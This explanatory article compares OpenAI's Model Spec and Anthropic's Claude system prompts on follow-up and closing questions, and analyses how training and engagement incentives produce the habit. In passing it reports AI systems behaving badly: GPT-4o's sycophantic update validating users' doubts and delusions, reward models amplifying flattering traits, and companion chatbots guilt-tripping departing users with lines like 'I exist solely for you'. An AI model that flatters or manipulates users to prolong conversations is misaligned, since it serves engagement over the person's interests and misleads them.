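Readers can also give these endings too much weight. In its March 2026 account of the document, OpenAI says that the examples usually illustrate a hard case near a decision boundary, and that the goal is "not to simulate a full realistic conversation". In one example, a user says that Massachusetts is their favourite state. The passing reply agrees and asks for a favourite place or memory, while the failing replies point out that Massachusetts is technically a commonwealth. The example is about pedantry, and its closing question may be there only because the reply had to end somehow.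 The chapter is also mostly about personality, so it has far more small talk than a typical day of requests for code and recipes.

But in the same passage, OpenAI writes that an example should also demonstrate "the desired style of response". The Massachusetts reply could have ended after praising the state's coastline, but OpenAI chose to add a question. The endings are decent evidence that OpenAI considered a friendly question normal in casual chat in October 2025. They are poor evidence of how often it wanted one, because each example concerns a single reply, and an offer like "If you like, I can dive deeper" can become tiresome when repeated, even if it sounds considerate the first time.

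OpenAI seems to have run into this problem. On 16 March 2026, it announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", and gave "If you want…" as an example. That phrase is very close to the wording that passes in the First World War example.

### Does the Model Spec forbid questions that increase engagement?

A follow-up question can benefit the company as well as the user, because people who answer it stay in the app longer. The most relevant rule is a root-level section called "No other objectives", where OpenAI forbids the model from pursuing any goal that doesn't follow from the Model Spec or its instructions. The forbidden goals listed there include "revenue or upsell", self-preservation and acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, but not engagement or time spent in the app.

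The list is illustrative, since OpenAI introduces it with "including but not limited to". A model that asked questions to lengthen conversations would break the rule even though the list doesn't mention this. The rule allows goals that come from a developer's instructions. If the maker of a companion app tells the model to end every reply with a question, the model isn't pursuing its own goal by doing so.

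The section's only example is about revenue. A user short of money asks whether to upgrade from the free plan, and the assistant says the free plan may still serve them well. OpenAI could have added a similar example about time, in which a user mentions that they should be asleep and the assistant answers their question without asking a follow-up.

In March 2026, OpenAI described the section in broader terms, as a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The October 2025 text of the section doesn't mention time, so OpenAI had either changed the text by March or was describing what it took the section to imply. The word "non-beneficial" matters because some extra time is probably good for the user, such as another twenty minutes of Spanish practice prompted by a follow-up question.

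The two versions also differ in who has to comply: the October text covers the model's goals, while the March description covers what OpenAI optimizes for. If training happened to reward replies that end with a question, a model can acquire the habit of asking one without having any goal of keeping people in the app. A ban on extra goals wouldn't cover that habit, but a commitment about how OpenAI trains its models might.

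OpenAI has made a similar promise outside the Model Spec. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes a company blog post: "We're not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT". According to the article, OpenAI now prioritizes user satisfaction, completed tasks and general usefulness. A company that aims for satisfaction could still end up with a model that asks a lot of follow-up questions if people give higher ratings to replies that end with a friendly question.

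Another root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", limits some invitations to keep talking. OpenAI added it on 27 October 2025 to discourage behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The style chapter gives an example of a closing offer that avoids this. A user is grieving for their father and thinks their friends are tired of hearing about it. The assistant suggests a support group, a therapist and a journal before saying that it is also there to listen. Offering only to listen would have encouraged the user to rely on the assistant instead of on other people.

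### What has changed since October 2025

OpenAI's release notes describe four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The table also includes the first draft and the October 2026 version.

| Version | Change most relevant to follow-up questions |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | Follow-up questions depend on the "interactive" setting |
| 12 September 2025 | More principles and examples for the default personality; new section "No other objectives" |
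| 27 October 2025 | New section "Respect real-world ties" |
| 18 December 2025 | New principles for users under 18; minor edits elsewhere |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer principles on how the assistant should relate to teenagers; small changes elsewhere |
| 29 October 2026 | Most of the detailed style rules removed |

Some of the personality examples, such as those about birds and encryption, may date from the September 2025 update. The notes for December 2025 and August 2026 list no change to the rules on follow-ups, although either update could have changed a few words of them.

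In the December version, messages no longer have the settings field that once contained the "interactive" switch, according to a copy of the version's opening on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. Messages can still include other information about their purpose, such as an indication that the model should follow the principles for teenagers.

Those principles apply to users aged 13 to 17, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). OpenAI includes no general rule on follow-up questions in its summary of them, but it does tell the model to encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk of harm. A reply to a teenager in distress might therefore end with "Is there an adult you could tell tonight?", while a reply to an adult might end with an offer to keep talking.

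The October 2026 version matters most to anyone who wants to rely on these passages. If OpenAI cut the examples along with the detailed style rules, it removed the bias towards closing questions, but also the clearest illustrations of a bad closing question. The rule against questions that merely keep the conversation going was in the style chapter too, so a user who wants to quote it in a complaint would need to check that it is still there.

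## What Anthropic's system prompts tell Claude about questions

Anthropic's instructions about questions are much shorter than OpenAI's, usually only a sentence or two. The company has changed them several times since February 2025. In most versions it limits Claude to one question per reply, and since April 2026 it has also told Claude to let people end the conversation. In some of the 2026 prompts, it went further and told Claude not to encourage people to keep talking.

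### From a required offer to a limit of one

The prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the blog post *Evolution of Claude system prompts* dates to February 2025, required Claude to ask after writing code whether the user would like an explanation, and to explain the code only if they said yes. Someone who wanted a script to rename their holiday photos would get the script and then "Would you like me to explain how it works?" This kept the reply short for people who only wanted to run the script, but a programmer who asked for ten scripts would get the same question ten times.

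Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to ask one short follow-up question in ordinary conversation, though the model did not always have to. Anthropic also told the model that it "can lead or drive the conversation" and suggest topics, which probably encouraged questions.

For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic dropped the offer to explain code but required a closing question when a user seemed to have bad intentions, especially towards children or other vulnerable people. Claude had to decline briefly and then ask if there was anything else it could help with, which may have served mostly to change the subject. The prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, from autumn 2025, no longer include this instruction.

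The Claude 4 prompts also contain a sentence that Anthropic has kept in some form in most versions since. In general conversation, Claude "doesn't always ask questions" and, when it does, "tries to avoid overwhelming the person with more than one question per response". For the 4.5 models, Anthropic added that Claude should try to address an ambiguous query before asking about it. Both instructions are still in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026). (Anthropic translates the titles of these pages into many languages, but leaves the prompts in English.)

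Anthropic had shortened the limit to "avoids more than one per response" by 28 May 2026, the date of the prompt in its *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). It had also removed the words "in general conversation" and the explanation that several questions can overwhelm people. On paper, the limit became slightly stricter and now covered coding tasks as well as chats. But Anthropic shortened many unrelated lines at about the same time, so it may only have wanted a shorter prompt.

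### What a limit of one leaves open

The limit of one question per reply doesn't stop Claude from asking a question after every answer. If a user sends 20 messages, Claude could ask 20 questions and stay within the limit. The words "doesn't always" rule out only asking every time, so Claude could ask anywhere from zero to 19 questions across those 20 replies and still follow both instructions.

Anthropic may have left open how often Claude should ask questions because no single rate suits everyone. Someone practising Spanish probably wants a question in nearly every reply, while someone converting ounces to grams wants none. But the sentence doesn't help Claude tell these users apart, so the actual rate depends on training and the conversation.

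Counting questions is also harder than it sounds, because one question can contain several offers. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 for the birthday banner, the reply ended with a single question that offered to add the boy's name, add his age or change the colours. Claude could also stay within the limit while adding several offers phrased as statements, such as "I can also make matching invitations".

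Anthropic's own instructions stretch the limit on questions in one case. Under the prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 on 9 November 2026, Claude should ask for a child's age and weight if a user wants a dose of medicine for the child and gives neither. "How old is she, and what does she weigh?" is one sentence that asks for two facts. Few parents would object, since a small error in an infant's dose can cause harm.

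### Letting people leave

Anthropic added a rule about goodbyes when it released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. In the launch prompt, the oldest on its page *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude that if a user indicates they are ready to end the conversation, it should respect that and not ask them to stay or "try to elicit another turn" (another message). Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, interpreted this as an attempt to make Claude less pushy.

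If a user writes "Thanks, I'm going to bed", Claude can reply "Sleep well!" but shouldn't add "Shall we plan tomorrow's dinner first?" OpenAI shows the same behavior in its "Talk to you later!" example, but Anthropic states it as a general rule.

The rule applies only once the user signals that they want to stop. People who have what they need often just close the app, so the rule doesn't stop Claude from ending its last reply with a question. It is less clear whether a plain "thanks" counts as a signal. OpenAI tells its models not to treat it as the end of a conversation, while Anthropic leaves Claude to judge.

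Anthropic put the rule in the part of the prompt about refusing requests, alongside instructions on weapons and malware. The wording doesn't limit it to refusals, so it presumably applies to every chat.

The launch prompt for Opus 4.7 also had a longer passage on clarifying questions. When a request leaves out minor details, Anthropic wrote, people usually want an attempt straight away, "not to be interviewed first". Anthropic told Claude to ask first only if it could not answer otherwise, for example because the user mentioned a missing attachment. If a tool such as a calendar could supply the missing fact, Claude was to check the tool before asking. By 9 November 2026 Anthropic had removed this passage from the model's prompt, but the prompt still told Claude to attempt an answer first and to look for a suitable tool.

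### A stricter rule that came and went

The prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 has the goodbye rule and a paragraph that goes further, in which Anthropic writes that Claude does not want to foster over-reliance on itself or encourage continued engagement. Anthropic also writes that Claude never asks a person to keep talking or expresses a wish for them to continue, doesn't thank people merely for reaching out, and avoids repeating that it is willing to go on talking. The same paragraph is in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), dated 9 June.

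A narrow reading of this instruction fits better than a literal one, which could forbid every follow-up question because any question encourages the user to write back. Anthropic can't have meant that, since it also told both models how many questions they could ask in a reply. The paragraph also comes at the end of the instructions on user wellbeing, just after several about people in distress. Under the narrow reading, "Want this as a table?" is acceptable, but "I'm always here if you want to keep talking" is not, especially if Claude repeats it.

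The reply that OpenAI approves for the grieving user ends with an offer to listen, but it would probably comply with Anthropic's system prompt too, because Claude was only told to avoid *reiterating* its willingness to talk.

This paragraph predates May. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an annotated comparison of leaked prompts, shows it in the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 20 March 2026 but not in the one for Opus 4.7 in April. Anthropic's published text for Opus 4.7 doesn't have it either. The annotator thinks the goodbye rule replaced part of it. If so, Anthropic swapped a broad rule for a narrow one in April, then used both for its next two models.

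Anthropic removed the broad rule again in September. Willison compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and published a list of the changes, which was written by GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. He chose that model partly because he didn't trust Claude to summarize its own instructions. According to the list, Anthropic had dropped rules against thanking users for reaching out, inviting them to continue the conversation and repeating Claude's willingness to talk.

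The entire paragraph is indeed missing from Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September. However, the list doesn't mention that Anthropic also removed the limit of one question per reply, or that it kept the goodbye rule. These omissions aren't exactly errors, because the model was told to pick out only the most interesting changes. But someone who read only the list might think Claude was now allowed to beg a departing user to stay. They also wouldn't learn that the one-question limit was gone, which probably matters more in an ordinary chat.

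Anthropic also gave Fable 5.1 a new reason to make closing offers by telling it that it could spread an answer over several turns and "let the person know that it has more to add". In one of the prompt's sample replies, Claude declines a user's request for a copy of the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, offers to draw an original cover, and ends by asking what title the user would want on it.

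This prompt has the loosest rules on follow-up questions of the 2026 prompts discussed here. Anthropic may have wanted more of these questions, or it may have deleted rules that a newer model no longer needed.

### What the constitution adds

Anthropic also trains Claude using a model specification, which it calls Claude's constitution. The version published in January 2026 doesn't limit the number of questions in a reply. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging in the way a trusted friend is, so that people come back because Claude is good for them, not because they feel compelled to. It contrasts this with apps that hold people's attention at the expense of their long-term interests.

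The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

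The over-reliance paragraph turned part of this into fixed rules, which were sometimes stricter than the constitution. Suppose a user has been practising Spanish with Claude for ten minutes and wants to be fluent by June. If Claude said "Keep going, you're close to getting the past tense", it would be encouraging more conversation, which Fable 5's prompt forbade, at least read literally. The constitution probably allows it, because the user would endorse another ten minutes. But a fixed rule is easier to follow, and it protects a lonely user whom Claude has mistaken for a contented one.

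Without the paragraph, Claude has to rely more on what it learned in training. The constitution still applied to Fable 5.1, so removing the rule did not give the model permission to encourage dependence.

### The latest wording

Both versions of the Claude Opus 5 prompt, dated 30 October and 9 November 2026, include the one-question limit and the goodbye rule but not the over-reliance paragraph. Anthropic also tells this model to engage in authentic conversation by "asking specific and relevant questions, showing genuine curiosity" and avoiding generic statements. This resembles OpenAI's advice to ask relevant, specific questions. Anthropic may have revived the instruction from an earlier prompt, since *Evolution of Claude system prompts* reports that it added rules on authentic conversation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024.

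The curiosity line encourages Claude to ask a guitarist "Which song are you learning?" instead of "Anything else?" The limit on questions keeps Claude from also asking about the guitar, but neither specifies when Claude should ask nothing.

Other parts of the Opus 5 prompt cover particular situations:

- If a user wants help deciding how to vote and hasn't mentioned their views, Claude first gives a short, neutral rundown and then asks what matters most to them.
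- If Claude suspects that someone is in a mental health crisis, it avoids questions that assess their safety. It can express concern and offer resources instead.
- If someone asks about suicide for research or general information, Claude adds at the end that it can help them find support if they are struggling themselves.

The last of these is a closing offer that Anthropic wants Claude to make every time. Claude might reasonably still make it to a user who has told it to leave out all closing offers.

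Anthropic writes a separate prompt for each model, so its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, may have different rules from Opus 5. The prompt for Opus 4.7, also updated on 9 November, has the limit and the goodbye rule but not the curiosity line.

### One reply under each version

Suppose someone asks why their guitar buzzes when they play an F chord, and Claude replies:

> Your first finger probably isn't pressing all the strings evenly. Roll it slightly onto its side and move it closer to the fret. What are you learning to play? I'd love to keep chatting about it.

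The table shows whether this reply and two variations of it follow each version's rules on questions and continued conversation. In the first variation, the user has just written "That fixed it, goodnight!" and Claude ends with the same last two sentences. In the second, Claude adds a second question, "Do you have a teacher?"

| Prompt | Original reply | After "goodnight" | With a second question |
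|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Claude 4 models, May 2025 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Claude 4.5 models, September 2025 to January 2026 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, May and June 2026 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Opus 5, November 2026 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

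The original reply fails only under the prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because its last sentence includes "I'd love to keep chatting about it". Without those words, it would pass in every row, as would a reply that stopped after the advice about the finger. None of these prompts forbids an ordinary closing question such as "What are you learning to play?", and none requires one here.

Some of the failures are also mild. In the earlier versions, Claude only "tries to avoid" a second question, so an occasional extra one is a minor lapse. The goodbye rule is not qualified in this way.

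### Feedback goes to the company, not to Claude

Anthropic tells Claude to mention the thumbs-down button when someone seems unhappy, but none of these prompts includes an instruction to ask "Did that help?" The user therefore has to show dissatisfaction first, whereas a satisfaction check also goes to people who may have no complaint.

Anthropic has weakened this instruction over time. In May 2025, it told Claude to respond normally to an unhappy or rude user, then explain that it could not learn from the current conversation but that the user could press the button to send Anthropic feedback. In the autumn 2025 prompts, Claude still "informs the user" about the button but no longer explains that it cannot learn from the conversation. By January 2026, Anthropic had written that Claude "can also let the person know", which makes the reminder optional. It remains optional in the November 2026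 prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

The optional version is probably better for users. Someone who has complained to Claude four times about a broken formula needs it fixed and doesn't need a reminder about a button each time. The removed explanation was useful, however, because it made clear that complaining to Claude wouldn't improve its later conversations.

The feedback button is a limited replacement for a clarifying question. It lets Anthropic learn what some annoyed users dislike, but gives Claude nothing it can use in the current chat. If a user says "This isn't what I meant", asking "Which column should it add up?" is likely to help them more than the button. Anthropic allows both, since it also tells Claude to respond normally.

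### What Anthropic doesn't publish

Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, and Claude receives that version in only some of the chats where web search is off. In every other chat, including all those with search on, Claude gets a version that users can't look up. A user who reads the one-question limit on Anthropic's website therefore can't be sure Claude was given it in their own chat.

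The leaked Opus 4.7 prompt suggests that the unpublished parts also contain rules on questions. One section requires Claude to search for current facts "instead of answering from its priors and offering to check". If a user asks the price of a train ticket, for example, Claude should look up the fare rather than give an old figure and ask, "Want me to check today's price?"

In another section, Anthropic suggests that Claude can end a reply with "I can also put this in a Word doc if you'd like" when the text might be better as a file, since creating a Word document takes longer than replying in the chat. The offer isn't a question, so the one-question limit doesn't cover it.

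Leaked prompts may be inaccurate, as may any model's account of its own instructions. But where this one overlaps with Anthropic's published texts, the wording is often identical. If the Word passage is accurate, some of the closing offers people see result from an instruction, not just from training.

Anthropic also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. In April 2026, Willison asked Claude to list its tools and got 23 names, starting with "ask_user_input_v0". The name suggests that the tool lets Claude ask users questions through the app. Its description may contain another rule that users can't check, about when to ask a clarifying question.

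### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules compared

OpenAI encourages follow-ups more readily, while most of Anthropic's rules restrain them. The table compares the October 2025 Model Spec with Anthropic's November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5.

| Kind of question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the burden of asking | Try to answer first, then ask one question at most |
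| Satisfaction check | Encouraged in interactive chat | No instruction to ask; Claude may mention the thumbs-down button to an unhappy user |
| Closing offer | Encouraged in interactive chat; typically left out after a clear question in voice | No general rule, but an offer phrased as a question counts towards the limit of one |
| Conversational question | Should be relevant and specific, and not merely prolong the chat | Should be specific, relevant and curious, with a limit of one |
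| Any question after a goodbye | Rejected in an example | Forbidden if it tries to elicit another turn |

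## Where the habit of ending with a question comes from

Models often end a reply with a question that nothing in the prompt calls for. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) sent the same 500 prompts to ten models and compared each reply with one from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Another AI model judged which of the two replies, if either, ended with a follow-up question. The table shows roughly how much more often each model ended with a question than GPT-4o did.

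| Model | Difference from GPT-4o, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | +46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +23 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | +7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 |

A second AI judge gave figures within about 10 points of these. The researchers called the models through APIs, which don't give Claude the system prompt used in Anthropic's apps, so Opus 4.7's questions probably come from training. Training can also weaken the habit, since GPT-5.1 Chat asked far fewer questions than GPT-5 Chat.

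The habit may also depend on the topic. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) found soft follow-up offers in only about 4% of GPT-5.4's answers to 383 prompts about purchases. The study probably missed some offers because it searched for a limited list of phrases, and the prompts came from brand monitoring, not ordinary chat.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it to imitate "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". The model then writes its own replies, OpenAI scores them using reward signals, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

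One common source of scores is a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. To build one, a developer shows people two replies to the same prompt, asks which is better, and trains the reward model on their choices.

The habit of ending replies with an offer can arise without anyone deciding on it. Suppose people compare two equally good explanations of why a loaf didn't rise, and one ends with "Want a recipe that's harder to get wrong?" If they prefer that explanation 55% of the time, the reward model will learn to score it slightly higher.

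In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how much training can magnify a small difference in scores. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the process just described, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Their mathematics also applies to other traits.

In the most widely used kind of reward model, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one reply to the other. For a 55% preference, that is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Training then multiplies the probability of each reply by *e* raised to the power of β times its score, and rescales the probabilities to total 100%. β sets how hard training pushes the model towards high scores and away from its starting behaviour.

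If people prefer the reply with an offer in a share *w* of comparisons, and nothing else affects the scores, the two steps combine into one formula:

new odds of an offer = old odds × (*w* / (1 − *w*))^β

Suppose the model makes an offer in 20% of its replies before this training, and *w* is 55%.

| Training pressure (β) | Replies with a closing offer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
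| 20 | 93% |
| 30 | 99% |

In every row, people would choose the reply without an offer in 45% of comparisons, but at a β of 20 the model leaves the offer out only 7% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this kind of training, also notes that a small gap in scores can shift a large amount of probability when β is large.

Something similar happens when a system writes several drafts and sends the one with the highest score. If it writes 16 drafts, each with a 20% chance of containing an offer, there is a 97% chance that at least one has an offer. If the drafts are otherwise equally good, even a tiny bonus for offers will make the system choose a draft with an offer over one without.

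The starting rate also matters. If the model initially makes offers in 1% of its replies instead of 20%, a β of 20 raises the share to only 36%. This kind of training amplifies what the model already does, so it has little effect on something the model almost never does.

These figures are invented, and real replies differ in many ways at once. But Shapira and colleagues found the same process in their experiments on sycophancy, where gaps in the reward were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derived the smallest correction that stops the increase, which is a penalty on the unwanted trait. In the bread example, subtracting 0.20 from the score of every reply with an offer would keep the share of such replies at 20%.

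### Do people prefer replies that end with a question?

The most obvious explanation for the habit is that people like replies that sound attentive. Findeis and colleagues tested whether they do, using three datasets in which people chose between replies. MultiPref contains judgements from experts and non-experts, PRISM covers conversations about controversial and value-laden subjects, and Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare two models' replies. The last column of the table applies the formula to each result, with a starting rate of 20% and a β of 10.

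| Collection | Comparisons in which the replies differed on this trait | People chose the reply with the question | Offers after training, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 13% | 59% | 90% |
| PRISM | 28% | 58% | 86% |
| Chatbot Arena | 20% | 43% | 1% |

The evidence is therefore mixed. Training on choices like those in MultiPref could produce a model that nearly always asks a question, while training on choices like those in Chatbot Arena could almost eliminate the habit. The Arena figures come from the summer of 2024, before some of the models that ask most often in the first table existed, so the result can't be explained by users being tired of those models' questions.

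The figures also don't prove that the question itself affected which reply people chose. When two replies differed in friendliness, the people in MultiPref chose the friendlier one 71% of the time, and a friendly reply may be more likely to end with a question. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to reward the question, because it learns from whatever tends to appear in the chosen replies.

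A reward model may even exaggerate people's tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how strongly reward models and other AI judges respond to surface features such as length, lists and jargon. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Judging by its list of features, the study didn't test closing questions, so its results only make it more plausible that a reward model could favour them more than people do.

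### What thumbs-up data did to ChatGPT

OpenAI has documented one case in which user ratings probably helped give a model a bad habit. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. One of the changes was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

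The model did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model anyway. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday after the release to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, copied to OpenAI's forum by a user). This could apply to closing offers too, since a rating of one reply doesn't reflect how tiresome the same offer becomes with repetition.

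OpenAI doesn't mention closing questions in either account or say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data rather than the other changes. Still, the accounts make the ratings explanation more credible, because they show that a company can add a signal of what users like, get good test results and still release a model whose manner it regrets. A needless offer is also a much milder fault than validating someone's delusion, so it could go uncorrected for longer.

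### Does the developer gain from longer conversations?

A second explanation is commercial. If each reply invites another message, people use the product more, and some may eventually pay for it.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. On the same day, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But the company also wrote that it pays attention to whether people "return daily, weekly, or monthly", and that people will want to subscribe if ChatGPT helps them.

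The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that a New York Times investigation found OpenAI had optimized the chatbot specifically to increase interaction. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, although the two may partly concern different measures, since a company can try to increase the number of visits while ignoring how long each one lasts.

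A closing offer, such as an offer to make a table, lengthens today's conversation, but it isn't clear that it brings the user back tomorrow. Longer conversations also cost the developer money, because it pays for the computing behind every reply, while a subscriber on a fixed monthly plan pays the same for ten messages as for a hundred.

Usage can also influence training without anyone intending to prolong conversations. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on a small share of users and looks at measures including their ratings and "usage patterns". Suppose one candidate model ends every reply with an offer, and users accept one offer in ten. Each request then leads to about 1.11 replies (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + ...), so the model appears to get 11% more use than an otherwise identical one. Someone comparing the two could easily take this as evidence that people find it more useful. Sometimes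 they would be right, since a person who accepts an offer presumably wants the result.

The commercial interest in frequent use is documented, but OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gives usage in these decisions, so any effect on closing questions is an inference. The figures for Claude are some evidence that a model can develop the habit even if its developer isn't aiming for longer conversations. Opus 4.7 asked many more follow-up questions than GPT-4o, even though Anthropic says it wants people to return only because Claude is good for them.

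### Learning from replies that end in questions

The habit could also start earlier in training, when the model imitates ideal responses and may copy their closing questions. Documentation shows that OpenAI trains on such responses, but not how they end. The closest public evidence is the Model Spec's chapter on style, where nearly half of the good replies end with a question or an offer.

Existing models write some of the ideal responses used in training, so a new model may pick up their habits. If a developer trains it on an older model's replies without removing the closing offers, the new model will learn to make them too, even if no current employee wants them.

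Imitation and ratings can also work together. For example, imitation may bring the share of replies with an offer to 20%, and a slight preference among raters may then raise it to 93%. A developer could measure each one's contribution by counting the offers after each stage of training. If the share is already 90% after the model has imitated the ideal responses, raters' preferences can't be the main cause. Outsiders could do the same with an open model if its developer has released the versions from each stage.

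### Why ratings can discourage clarifying questions

The same kind of training may make clarifying questions too rare. A follow-up question comes with a finished answer, so the rater loses almost nothing. But a clarifying question often replaces the answer, and it helps only after the user has replied.

In standard practice, raters see the conversation so far and rank several possible next replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why the models of the time often guessed what an ambiguous request meant. Suppose three of five raters take "Who won the football?" to mean soccer and two take it to mean American football. A confident answer about soccer looks complete to the three, while "Which kind of football?" leaves all five without an answer.

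The researchers solve this by judging replies one exchange later. The user says which first reply was better only after answering the clarifying question and seeing the model's final answer. In the football example, the question now satisfies all five people and the immediate answer satisfies three, so the model learns to ask.

To train models this way without recruiting thousands of people, the researchers simulated the users. They started with factual questions to which several people had already given answers they considered correct, and treated each answer as a different user's intention. For every clarifying question, one model wrote the reply each user would give, and a second model then produced a final answer. The score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. If asking and answering immediately scored the same, the researchers favored answering, to discourage needless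 questions.

The researchers trained three small open models and tested them on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The new method improved the models' F1 score by 4 to 5% compared with standard ratings. F1 combines the share of expected answers a model finds with the share of its own answers that are right. A version trained to decide when to ask a clarifying question made that decision about 3% more accurately than existing methods.

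These gains are modest, and they come from simulated users who never get bored or close the app. The tests also covered only questions with answers a few words long. In terms of the trade-off described earlier, the method measures *p* well but barely accounts for *Q*, because the inconvenience of a question counts only in a tie. A question that helps one user in a hundred would therefore beat an immediate answer, even though the other 99 would wait without any benefit.

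*CollabLLM* (2025) applies the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a simulator generates ways the conversation could continue. The method scores the reply by how well the whole conversations that result meet the user's goal, then trains the model to prefer replies with higher scores. Asking how many guests are coming can then score well because it leads to a better party plan four messages later.

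Training a model to look beyond its next reply doesn't automatically remove needless follow-ups, because the result depends heavily on how the developer scores a conversation. If the score reflects whether the user got a good party plan without much effort, training favors a question about the guests over one about the best party the user ever went to. If the score rises with every extra message, the model will learn to hint at more to come so that the user keeps replying.

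Asking people at the end how satisfied they are may not be enough either. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who answered an assistant's clarifying questions before getting a recommendation were more satisfied and felt that the reply matched their needs better. But they spent less time checking the reply, and more often accepted it unchanged even when it was faulty. For example, someone who has told an assistant their budget may assume that any hotel it suggests is within that budget. Ratings of whole conversations could therefore overvalue clarifying questions, which ratings of single replies may undervalue.

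### Whom does a follow-up question serve?

Many follow-up questions benefit both the user and the developer. A useful test is whether a question would still be worth asking if the user's next message brought the developer no data, no subscription and no improvement in its usage figures.

"Do you want me to turn the plan into a checklist with dates?" passes if the party is two months away and the user has a lot to arrange, because the checklist would be just as helpful if the developer earned nothing from it.

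*Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), a paper on customer service chatbots, includes a prompt that can lead to questions that serve no purpose. To obtain a particular piece of information from the customer, the chatbot waits for a suitable moment, answers the customer's question, adds a sentence to change the subject, and asks for the information. Suppose a customer wants to know when a parcel will arrive, and the chatbot gives the date and then asks how many people live in the household. If the shop had no use for the number, there would be no reason to ask. But the same prompt could produce "Is there a neighbour who can take it in?", which is worth asking because it might save the customer a trip to the depot.

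The test can also separate similar cases. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge to look for "uncalled-for engagement patterns" in a conversation. These include cliffhangers, which hold back information the assistant could give at once, and invitations such as "Try it and let me know!" A cliffhanger fails the test because the user would be better off with the whole answer. "Try it and let me know" is more defensible after advice on a dripping tap, since the first repair may not work and the assistant could then suggest another.

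Companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners, provide much clearer examples of failure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines what these chatbots write when a user says goodbye. Some of the messages seemed designed to make the user feel guilty, such as "I exist solely for you". The researchers also tested such tactics in a controlled chat to see whether they kept people talking and, if so, whether people stayed out of curiosity, guilt, anger or enjoyment. They expected curiosity to be the main reason. The reason matters because someone who stays out of guilt gets less from the conversation than someone who enjoys it.

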